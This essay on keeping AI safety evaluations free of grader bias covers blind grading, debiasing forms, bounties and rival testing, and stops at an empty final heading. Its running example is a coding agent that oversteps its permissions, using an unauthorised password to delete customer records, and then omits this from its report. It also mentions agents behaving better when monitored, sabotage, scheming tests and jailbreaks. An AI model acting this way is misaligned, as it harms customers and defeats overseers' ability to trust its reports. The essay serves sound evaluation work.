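It's harder to show that bias is common in physics. The physicists Klein and Roodman looked at the history of four measured quantities and found that new measurements tended to be closer to the average published at the time than to the value accepted later. You'd expect this if teams kept looking for errors until their result resembled earlier ones. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) points out that the big jumps in value came with big improvements in accuracy, so a change of technique could explain the pattern without any bias. Klein and Roodman wrote that they couldn't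 say conclusively whether bias had influenced the measurements, but they recommended blinding to rule it out.

Blinding usually slows an analysis, and it can stop physicists from noticing systematic errors or unexpected events in the data they have hidden.

The psychologist MacCoun and the Nobel-winning physicist Perlmutter (2015) argued in *Nature* that other sciences should adopt blind analysis. According to Inside Higher Ed, they listed motives that distort what people infer from data, including the desire to support one's own theory, refute a competitor and be first. These three motives also exist at AI companies.

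### Grading the coding agent blind

Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that a blinding procedure needs at least two parties, because someone has to know what is hidden from the others. For the coding agent, a key-holder gives every transcript a random code and keeps the list that links codes to models. The key-holder shouldn't grade anything or report to the product lead.

A program removes the model's name, its version and the developer's name wherever they occur, including in file paths and error messages. It also shifts all the dates in a transcript by the same random amount, which hides when the test took place but preserves the order and timing of events. Someone who won't be grading then reads a sample to see what the program missed.

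The key-holder mixes in 500 transcripts from older and rival models, which did the same tasks with the same tools. The new agent still produced 80% of the 2,500 transcripts, so a grader who knew this and wanted it to pass could be lenient with everything. The key-holder can weaken that temptation by picking other models that fail more often. If they fail in 8% of their transcripts, the 500 will contain 40 failures, as many as the agent's 2,000. A grader who excuses a serious failure then has only an even chance of helping the agent.

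Graders also shouldn't see the running count or anyone else's verdicts. Otherwise, a grader could know that the count is 20 and that one more failure, the 21st, will fail the agent. Employees may already have heard about the 1% rule, but it's of little use to them without the count. If five graders each receive 500 transcripts at random, each will see about 16 failures and won't know how many are the agent's.

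For each transcript, the grader gets information in a fixed order and commits to a verdict before seeing more:

| Step | What the grader sees | What the grader records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task, the commands the model ran and their results | A verdict, with a reason |
| 2 | The model's reasoning and its final report | Any change to the verdict, and why |
| 3 | Records of what the customer had allowed | Any further change, and why |
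| 4 | Nothing new | A guess at which model it was |

In the database case, the grader would first see only the instruction and the deletion, and would probably record a failure. They would then read the remark about a staged copy. They could change the verdict, but would have to explain in writing why the remark made the deletion acceptable. Some commands look worse than they were until the grader reads the reasoning behind them, so the team should expect legitimate changes. It should decide in advance which verdict counts, and report how many verdicts changed in each direction.

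The re-check also has to happen before the unmasking, with reviewers who know neither the source of a transcript nor its first grade. Suppose blind graders find 36 of the agent's 40 failures. Reviewers who knew the source and wanted the agent to pass could cut that to about 22, as in the earlier example. Blind reviewers might wrongly dismiss a tenth of the 36 through ordinary mistakes, but about 32 would remain and the agent would clearly fail.

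Once grading is done, the key-holder matches the codes to the models, and the team accepts the failure count. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, physicists have an unwritten rule that nothing should change after unblinding unless people would think you stupid not to change it. Its example is a search for dark matter in which every candidate appears at midnight on the first weekend of the month. The equivalent here would be 36 failures that all came from one hour when the test server was broken.

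The 500 extra transcripts increase the grading work by a quarter. At ten minutes each, they take about 83 hours, or roughly two working days for each of the five graders. This seems manageable even on a tight release schedule.

### Blinding an AI grader

An AI grader needs blinding too, even though it has no financial stake. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to judge the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence in the instructions about the consequences of the scores. Without one, a version of DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses to one set of prompts as unsafe. It marked only 23.3% of them as unsafe when told that high scores would get the evaluated model deployed to millions of users. The researchers had predicted that this sentence would make the judges stricter.

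That was the largest drop in the study. The other two judges' rates on such responses both started at 38.7% and fell by 4.0 and 7.3 percentage points. Shifts on clearly harmful responses were mostly smaller, and a few were towards strictness, which again fits the idea that bias has more effect on ambiguous cases. The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words about the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. A keyword search can miss an indirect mention, but a team that only read the grader's reasoning would probably not have noticed the bias.

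All three judges are now old, and newer models may react differently. Still, leaving the consequences out of the grader's instructions has no downside. The instructions should omit the threshold, the name of the model being judged, and phrases like "final pre-release check".

### Testing whether the blinding worked

The guesses in the fourth step show whether the blinding worked. Raw accuracy is misleading because 80% of the transcripts come from the new agent, so a grader who always guessed "the agent" would be right 80% of the time. The key-holder can instead score each grader's guesses on 200 transcripts, 100 from the agent and 100 from other models, and tell the graders beforehand that the scored set will be split evenly.

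A grader who guesses at random between two sources for each of 200 transcripts will get 100 right on average, and between 86 and 114 about 95% of the time. If a grader gets 130 right, or 65%, something in the transcripts is revealing the source. A score within the range doesn't prove that the blinding was perfect, since a grader who can identify the source 55% of the time will typically get about 110.

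If graders guess above chance, a stake could have influenced their verdicts, but this doesn't prove that it did. The team should find out how they guessed. If they recognised a phrase that the new agent uses all the time, the program can remove it in the next round. But they may have reasoned that a well-behaved model was probably their own, in which case the verdict led to the guess. Drug trials have a similar problem, because an obvious side effect can reveal who got the drug, as Xu and colleagues note. Scoring the guesses separately for transcripts with and without failures helps to show whether graders recognised the model or inferred its identity from its behaviour.

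A more direct check uses transcripts that two graders have both read. When one grader thought a transcript came from their employer's agent and the other thought it came from a rival's, the team can check whether the first accepted more excuses. This comparison uses what the graders believed, even if they were wrong. To make sure the belief came before the verdict, the team can ask for some of the guesses after the first few lines of the transcript.

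Imperfect blinding is still worth having. In the example, a grader who always knew the source found 28 of the agent's failures, while a neutral grader found 36. Suppose the first grader has to guess the source, guesses correctly 65% of the time, and is lenient only when they believe the transcript is the agent's. They would then find about 31 of the agent's failures. They would also wrongly excuse some of the other models' failures, which would make the leniency easier to spot.

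### Where blind grading falls short

People who use a model every day will often recognise its writing, its way of planning a task and its code comments. An AI model could paraphrase the transcript to hide that style, but the exact words can matter. "This is probably a staged copy" and "I'll treat this as a staged copy" suggest different beliefs. A safer approach is to leave the commands and reasoning as they are and choose graders who don't know the model well. Showing the commands first also helps, because they probably reveal less of a model's style than its prose does.

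Some failures are visible only with context, such as an agent exceeding what a customer had allowed, so the grader sees the customers' records at the third step. Other failures show up only across many runs, such as an agent that behaves better whenever its instructions mention monitoring. To spot these, graders need to see a set of transcripts from one model together, and the key-holder can label that set "model K".

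Experts inside the company know what is about to launch. If the new agent is the only one that can use a web browser, they will recognize it even with its name removed. Giving the older models the same browser tool helps, and so does sending the most ambiguous transcripts to outsiders who don't follow the company's release plans. A small developer with one product may not be able to blind its own staff at all.

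Blind grading also can't correct for a biased choice of tests, and it could make matters worse if readers trusted the result more because the grading was blind.

### What to hide from red-teamers

A red-teamer spends days talking to a model and trying to break it, so hiding which model it is will rarely work for long. Surgeons have the same difficulty because they know which operation they are performing. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes how some trials avoided this by splitting the work. In one, a surgeon placed a catheter, then handed over to a technician, who either delivered the treatment or didn't. In others, the manufacturer loaded a device with or without an implant, so the surgeon using it couldn't tell whether it contained one.

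A developer can split red-teaming in a similar way. The key-holder could put the version of the agent planned for release and one or two older versions behind identical screens labelled A, B and C. The red-teamers would attack each version for the same number of hours. They might work out which is newest, but for the first few days they'd have less reason to go easy on any of them. Attacking the older versions takes time away from the new one, so this makes most sense when the versions are similar and the team can learn something about the others by attacking one.

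Even red-teamers who know which model they're testing don't need to know how many failures the team has counted, how close that is to the threshold, or whether colleagues have found anything serious. Without those facts, they can't time when they stop to get the result they want, whether that means stopping before the count gets too high for a pass or continuing just until it reaches 21 for a fail. Red-teamers learn a lot from one another's attacks, though, so the team could share promising techniques without sharing the tally.

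Red-teamers can also let others judge their results. A red-teamer who has spent a week on an attack may want it to count, while one who likes the model may dismiss something serious. If they send every transcript to the blind graders, including the attempts they consider failures, the graders decide what each one shows. This protects the judgment of what they found from their bias, but not the effort they put into looking. The evidence on drug harms suggests that the effort may matter more, since a red-teamer's position is closer to a carer's than to an assessor's.

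## Training and instructing evaluators to correct for bias

At a small developer, everyone who could grade its coding agent may recognise the agent and own shares in the company. The developer can still try to reduce their bias by instructing them, training them or making them explain their verdicts. Some of these methods work well in experiments, but most of the experiments dealt with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Graders with a stake also want a particular answer to be true, and methods that help people question their beliefs may not do much to correct for that.

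### Telling people to be fair

The simplest method is to ask people to be neutral. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested this on 391 law students who held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider trading case. Each student was randomly assigned to be the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or a judge, and afterwards predicted who would win. Half of the government's lawyers predicted a win for the government, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less.

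In two of the six classes, a random half of the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder, and 31 points among students who also got their roles in class but saw no reminder. With the reminder, the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from 0 to 52 points. The reminder may have helped somewhat, but the experiment is not a good reason to rely on it.

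Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to work much better. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes earlier research in which negotiators who learned about the bias remained just as biased and were no more likely to settle. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune, like the forensic experts who saw bias in others but not in themselves. Graders who attend a talk on motivated reasoning may likewise learn mostly to notice it in their colleagues.

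### Considering the opposite

Instructions seem to work better when they give people something specific to do. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research on whether it deters crime. People showed less bias when asked to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. Asking them to be fair and impartial didn't reduce their bias.

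A grader could ask the same kind of question about the transcript in which the coding agent deleted customer records, such as "Would I accept 'it was probably a staged copy' from a rival's model?" The 1984 experiment is fairly good evidence that this could help evaluators whose stake is a conviction, including a conviction that a developer is reckless. But the participants' money and careers did not depend on their answers.

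A later experiment with judges found less benefit. *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Sweden assessed whether a witness's earlier conviction made the witness less credible. Giving reasons for and against had a small benefit for the professionals and no clear benefit for the lay judges. Neither group was very biased to begin with, so there was little to correct.

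### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues report the strongest result in correcting bias among people with a real stake. They paired up 98 business students to settle a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages of case materials and had half an hour to agree on a payment, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they couldn't agree, the plaintiff received the $30,560 that a judge had awarded. The outcome counted towards the students' grades, so plaintiffs gained from a high payment and defendants from a low one. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award, with a reward for a close guess.

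Half of the pairs first read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, then listed the weaknesses in their own cases. Among the other pairs, plaintiffs' guesses were $21,783 higher than defendants' on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. Among the pairs who listed weaknesses, the gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle.

This is a large effect, but only 23 pairs listed weaknesses, so the remaining gap could plausibly have been as large as $17,000. Some students may also simply have adjusted their guesses to allow for the usual bias, because a longer version of the instructions, printed in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019), included the fact that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Graders couldn't do the same, because nobody can tell them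 how large their bias usually is.

Stark and Milyavsky ran a modified version with 468 law students, who acted as the two sides' lawyers. They cut a sentence from the instructions that they thought was too suggestive. Without the exercise of listing weaknesses, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted awards $8,172 higher than the defendant's lawyers did, a gap that could be chance (p = .07). The exercise removed that gap. But it barely changed the gap in what the two sides considered a fair payment, which was $16,351 without the exercise and $15,684 with it.

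That result matters for grading because deciding whether a deletion was "acceptable" is much like deciding what is fair. Asking graders to predict what an independent grader would decide may therefore be better than asking them again for their own judgment.

Practising lawyers have more to lose than students do. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers to choose a real case that was heading for trial, set a minimum goal and estimate their chance of achieving it. A randomly chosen group first had to give reasons why they might fail, but this made no difference to the estimates, which averaged 64.3% in both groups. The lawyers achieved their goals 57% of the time.

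The researchers suggested that people with more invested in a real case may be harder to debias. There are other possible explanations. Lawyers preparing for trial have probably already thought about what could go wrong, so writing it down may add little. The lawyers were also overconfident by only about 7 percentage points on average, so there was less bias to remove than in the motorcycle case.

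*Can you trust your lawyer's call?* (Jeklic, 2023), a study with 166 participants, found that claimants' advisers expected awards 69% higher than defendants' advisers did. Jeklic tried warning participants about the bias, having them consider the other side's perspective, and having them make a second estimate assuming their first was wrong. These methods reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

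The litigation experiments also suggest that timing matters. Babcock and colleagues report that students who learned their side only after reading the file showed no bias. If wanting a result mainly changes how people read the evidence, considering the opposite only after finishing the transcript may be too late. Graders should have the questions before they start reading.

### Training people with a game

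Two of the experiments on training used interventions much longer than a paragraph of instructions. Morewedge and colleagues' *Debiasing Decisions* (2015) reports medium to large reductions in bias after a single session with a computer game or an instructional video. People may do better on tests that resemble the training but then return to their old habits at work.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tests whether training affects a decision that resembles a product release. Graduate business students in Paris spent 80 to 100 minutes playing a game in which they searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tend to bring out players' biases. After each level, experts explained the biases, and the students got feedback on their own choices and more practice problems. Among other things, they learned to look for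 evidence that would prove a theory wrong.

In one of their ordinary classes, the students also worked through a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after lifting off in cold weather. Each student played the head of a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race. Withdrawing would certainly cost a lot of money, while racing risked an expensive engine failure. The story made racing look attractive, but the data showed that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature.

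To see this, students had to compare two graphs. One showed the temperatures at which engines had failed and looked inconclusive on its own. The other showed the temperatures at races without a failure. An executive reviewing the coding agent needs the same comparison. Suppose the agent failed in 20 of the 200 runs with a tight deadline and in 20 of the other 1,800. Its failure rate was 10% with a tight deadline and 1.1% without one, but an executive who saw only the 40 failures would find them evenly split and could conclude that deadlines were irrelevant.

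Nobody told the students that the game and the case were connected. Some happened to play the game before the class, and others were due to play it afterwards. Of the 108 untrained students, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 trained students (p = .022). The trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it. The effect was not significantly weaker among students trained about six weeks earlier than among those trained 11 days earlier.

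The students chose their own training sessions, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. The trained group scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the difference in decisions remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores. It also remained among the 50 students who played within a day before or after the class, where 50% of the trained students and 86% of the untrained students chose to race. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

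*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but a drop from 72.2% to 58.8% is about 19%, the figure now in the journal's abstract. Most trained students still chose to race, which was the wrong decision.

A harder problem for safety evaluation is that withdrawing from the race was the right answer. Training that only made people more cautious would have produced the same improvement here, but it would cause false alarms when a model was safe. The researchers found that lower confidence didn't explain the effect, which is some evidence that the training did more than make people cautious. Adding a second case in which the team should have raced would have tested this better.

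The students also had no real stake in the decision, since they didn't own the racing team and wouldn't lose a bonus if it withdrew. The study is promising evidence that training can reduce confirmation bias outside the laboratory, but we don't know whether it would still help a grader who hopes the model will pass.

### Imagining that the release has failed

In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why. The coding agent's evaluators might imagine that, six months after release, the agent has wiped a customer's database.

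In the conference poster *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports that premortems made people less overconfident but more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, than their own skill or effort. An evaluation team could easily do the same by blaming an imagined deletion on a password a customer had left in an old file, and not on a grader who had excused a similar deletion. A team that runs a premortem should ask specifically which of its own decisions let the failure through. A good answer would name a transcript to re-read or a test to add.

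### Who the evaluator answers to

Whether having to explain their verdicts makes evaluators think harder depends a lot on who is listening. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said it helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to others whom they respect and whose views they don't know. They also need to be free of pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

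A grader who reports to the product lead has none of these advantages. The grader knows that the lead wants a pass, so the easiest way to prepare for the conversation is to look for reasons the lead will like. *Do the Right Thing* describes a similar effect in a simulated meeting with staff from advertising agencies, where accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. The problem gets worse if the grader has already told the lead that the first 1,500 transcripts look fine, because reporting a serious failure in the next batch may mean admitting to having missed others.

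Making a whole team justify its decision can backfire too. Galinsky and Kray cite research in which this made groups focus even more narrowly on information that all members already had. If only one grader has noticed that the agent hides its deletions, the team may never discuss it.

In their 1999 review of this research, Lerner and Tetlock favoured holding people accountable for how they reached a judgment rather than for how it turned out. This approach suits safety evaluation, since years may pass before anyone learns that a verdict was wrong. The National Academies, discussing intelligence analysts, warn that accountability is "no panacea" and recommend careful field trials before relying on it.

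Before graders open a transcript, a developer could tell them that a reviewer from outside the product team will later ask about 20 of their verdicts, chosen at random. The reviewer would ask what they checked and which other explanations they considered, without saying which verdict looked right.

### A form to complete before signing

Of all these methods, writing down the case against one's own side has the best evidence against a real stake, though it is mixed. A developer could build it into grading with a short form for ambiguous transcripts. Here is how a grader might complete it for the database transcript:

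| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is your first verdict, and why? | Acceptable. The agent thought the database was a staged copy. |
| What is the strongest reading on which this is a failure? | The agent had orders to leave live customer systems alone. It used a password nobody had given it, deleted records on a guess and left this out of its report. |
| What evidence would settle it? | Anything the agent saw before the deletion that identified the database as a copy, and the customer's record of what the agent could use. |
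| Did you look for that evidence? What did you find? | Yes. I read every command and result before the deletion. Nothing identified a copy, and the agent didn't check. The customer had allowed access only to the test folder. |
| What would an independent grader probably decide? | Failure. |
| What is your final verdict? | Failure. I gave the agent credit for a belief it had no evidence for. |

The question about evidence matters most because a grader can write a convincing case for failure and then dismiss it without checking anything. If the evidence isn't available, the grader should say so and pass the transcript to someone else, rather than treat the missing evidence as a reason to accept the agent's excuse.

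Graders who mark an ambiguous transcript as a failure should complete a form giving the strongest reading on which the behaviour was acceptable. If only graders who passed a transcript had to argue the opposite case, the forms could only raise the failure count. This form also helps correct for graders who hope that the model will fail.

Filling in forms for 100 ambiguous transcripts would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each, and the benefit could vary widely. In the earlier example, a neutral grader found 36 of the coding agent's 40 failures and an interested grader found 28. If the form closed the same share of that gap as listing weaknesses did in the motorcycle case, the interested grader would find about 34. If it helped as little as in the case of the practising lawyers, the interested grader would still find 28.

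Even with 34 failures, the agent would pass if the team then re-checked only those failures and wrongly blamed bugs for 40% of them, because only about 20 would remain. Reviewers should therefore complete the form too, before they dismiss a failure as a bug.

### When the form becomes a formality

Some people skip this kind of exercise even when they have to do it only once. In a study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, 18 of the 212 lawyers asked for reasons they might fail gave none. A grader on their eightieth form, with a release due on Friday, will probably be more tempted to write whatever gets the form finished.

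When graders fill in forms to justify verdicts they have already reached, their answers usually show it. They repeat the same sentences on form after form, give a case for failure that nobody would believe, such as "a very strict reader might object", and claim to have looked for evidence without saying where. Timestamps can also help, since a grader who completes 30 forms in the last hour before the deadline is probably doing this.

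Forms that never change a verdict are also a warning sign, though the graders may have been right every time. To check, the evaluation lead can choose ten transcripts at random and ask someone who hasn't seen the forms to write the strongest case for the opposite verdict. If these cases are much stronger than the ones on the forms, the graders aren't really considering the opposite.

A form filled in without thought can be worse than no form, because a signed page of reasoning makes a careless verdict look careful. Requiring forms only for ambiguous transcripts, and having graders cite the exact lines they relied on, should make the forms harder to fill in without thinking. The developer could test whether the forms help by requiring them for a random half of the ambiguous transcripts and having outside graders judge all of those transcripts blind. If the outside graders disagree with the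 staff equally often on both halves, the staff could better spend the time on other work.

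## Having people with opposing stakes test the same model

A grader who fills in the form has to argue against the verdict they hope for. The developer could instead find someone who hopes for the opposite verdict. Courts work roughly this way. Each side looks for evidence the other would rather not find, and a judge with no stake decides.

Moore and colleagues' valuation experiment gives some support for using testers with opposing stakes. Sellers' agents privately valued the company too high on average and buyers' agents too low, but the midpoint between the two averages was $13.7 million, close to the experts' valuation of $14 million.

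Those two groups had the same information and leaned about equally far in opposite directions. There is no reason to expect this in a safety evaluation, where the developer's staff know far more about the model than its critics do. Suppose the coding agent had only 16 real failures and should pass. If the developer's team counted 8 and a hostile team counted 40, the average would be 24 and the agent would fail. Teams with opposing stakes are therefore more useful for finding evidence than for averaging their counts, and someone without a stake still has to weigh what they find.

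A developer has at least four ways to get people with opposing stakes to test the same model. The slowest is *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who expect opposite results design a study together and agree beforehand on which test will settle their disagreement.

| Form | Who argues for a fail | What they gain from one | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Red-teamers | Payment for each confirmed failure | Rewards many shallow findings |
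| Devil's advocate | A colleague told to do so | Usually nothing | Easy to ignore |
| Testing by a rival | Another developer | A weaker competitor | Gains from false alarms |
| Adversarial collaboration | People who already think the model is unsafe | Support for their view | Slow |

### Paying for each confirmed failure

A bounty gives red-teamers a reason to keep looking for failures after several tests find none, when someone who wants the model to pass would be tempted to stop. OpenAI (2025) mentions a bug bounty programme as part of its work against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

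A flat rate encourages red-teamers to look for whatever is easiest to find. Suppose the developer pays $500 per failure. In a week, a red-teamer could submit ten variations on a known weakness and earn $5,000, or look for a hidden flaw with a one-in-five chance of success and earn $100 on average. The developer would have to pay $25,000 for the hidden flaw to make the average earnings equal. If the developer paid only once for each underlying cause, the red-teamer would earn $500 for the ten variations, and a payment of $2,500 for the hidden flaw would match that on average.

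Blind graders should decide whether each reported failure counts. A product lead who has to pay for each one and may miss the release date has two reasons to reject it, while the red-teamer gains whenever an ambiguous transcript counts as a failure. The payments should come from outside the product team's budget. As with other exploratory red-teaming, the results should stay out of the 2,000 transcripts.

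### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A *devil's advocate* is someone a group appoints to argue against the view it prefers. This is easy to arrange, since a safety team can assign one member to argue that the coding agent should fail.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether an appointed critic works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment in which participants favoured low compensation in a case and learned that two other people agreed with them. In some groups, a third person argued for high compensation. Some participants believed this was the person's true opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. Both sets of participants heard the same arguments, which the experimenters had written in advance.

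Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier study a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to strengthen their original view. Their new experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate privately agreed with the assigned position and that another disagreed with it, but didn't know the third one's view. They produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the advocates. Even the advocate known to believe the assigned position was less effective, so the assignment itself may weaken an argument's effect.

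In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that sincere disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that you can't argue with someone who is only pretending. She also said a lone dissenter can free others to speak even when the dissenter is wrong.

Appointed critics may still have some use. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using another formal method of introducing dissent, but took longer. Both methods staged the dissent, so the study doesn't show how either compares with a sincere dissenter.

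The best critic of the coding agent is probably someone who already thinks it is unsafe. Convictions can bias a grader, but they help a critic who has no vote on the verdict. If nobody on the team has doubts, the developer can look for a critic outside. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants developers to let their embedded evaluators say publicly where they disagree.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

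In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. These models are now old, but the exercise is still useful evidence of how rivals judge each other.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, both had an opportunity to make a competitor look bad, and both reported results that favoured the competitor. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with something harmful. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* adds that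 Anthropic found some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in every model except o3. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse at resisting jailbreaks, and in tests of factual accuracy they declined to answer up to 70% of questions. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 did best in tests for scheming.

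The jailbreak results also show how a rival can raise false alarms without meaning to. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, and had an AI model grade the answers. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader often missed less blunt refusals, and these errors were more common for the Claude models. In one case, a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 gave lawful ways to choose tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure.

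OpenAI would have benefited from leaving this error in place, but it corrected it publicly. Another of its tests may have made Claude look better than it should have, because OpenAI reused prompts that red-teamers had written while attacking other specific models, and these may have missed Claude's own weak points. OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions from the comparison.

The exercise is weaker evidence about how rivals would behave if a release depended on the result, because every model was already public. Each company also knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have encouraged both to be fair, or to be lenient. Rivals also share some stakes, since a frightening result for one developer could bring stricter laws for all.

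Getting access to a competitor's model is another problem. SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. A developer would be even more reluctant to show a competitor an unreleased model. It could instead ask the competitor to write tests and have a neutral evaluator run and grade them. This would keep the main benefit of the 2025 exercise, that someone other than the developer chose what to test. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's tests covered specialised areas, such as whistleblowing, and helped to check its models outside the areas it prioritised.

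Companies and government testers have since examined models together. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), whose authors include researchers from Anthropic and UK AISI, describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. It follows 2025 tests of models from across the industry, including Anthropic's. When a company runs the same tests on its own models and its rivals', it is harder to judge some more leniently than others.

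### Kahneman and Hertwig's joint experiments

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried adversarial collaboration on a dispute about a famous reasoning error. After reading about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice, many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

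Hertwig thought the error should disappear when people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. If it remained, he suspected the reason would be that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues." He expected the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to prevent that reading. Kahneman predicted people would still make the error. Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

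They started with one experiment, and then each side could propose another. Different people estimated each category, so an average for either combined description that was clearly higher than the average for bank tellers revealed the error:

| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alongside one unrelated category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2. Alone (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
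| 3. Alongside five other categories, ranked first (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Hertwig's wording eliminated the error in his experiment, but the error returned in Kahneman's. If they had worked separately, each could have published his experiment as support for his view. By working together, they found that the result depended on whether people judged the description alone or alongside others, which none of them had expected. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error. Kahneman accepted that people sometimes avoid it, though the two still disagreed about why.

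A developer could easily run tests in which the coding agent behaves well, while a critic runs tests in which it doesn't. A joint study could show which difference between the tests explains the conflicting results.

The method was not as new as the three had believed. In an *Erratum* (2001), they acknowledged that Edwin Locke had earlier worked in a similar way with two scientific opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Their study also did not end the argument. A 2021 replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues, listed in FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, had mixed results overall but found no support for the explanation based on ambiguous wording.

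### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger project, Cogitate, tested two theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much a network can influence itself, and occurs mainly towards the back of the brain.

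*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a test of the two theories. Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed in advance on the predictions, what would count as passing or failing, and how to interpret each outcome. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images such as faces and letters.

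Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. Integrated information theory predicted that certain areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the image, but they did not. Both theories also made some correct predictions. Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* called the result effectively a draw, and Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict.

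Specific predictions failed in an experiment that the leaders of both camps had endorsed, but both camps disputed what the failures meant. In a reply published with the paper, supporters of integrated information theory pointed out that only 12 electrodes covered the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. They also objected that the final analysis had departed from the agreed rule for selecting electrodes. From the other camp, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* argues that the experiment confirmed several key predictions of global workspace theory. It also argues that the experiment could not test the most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because the participants had seen every image clearly.

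Supporters of global workspace theory have since stepped back from the prediction that failed. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a follow-up in animals, states that the theory makes no strong prediction about the moment when an image disappears. Its supporters may have learned from the result, or made the theory harder to test. Other scientists can judge which, because the original prediction is on record.

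Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that the study involved 42 scientists and took seven years. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told Zimmer that even a successful project of this kind can at best change the minds of people outside the two camps. That would be enough for a release decision, because the board needs to reach a sound conclusion even if the product lead and the red-teamer never agree.

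### A protocol for a disputed failure

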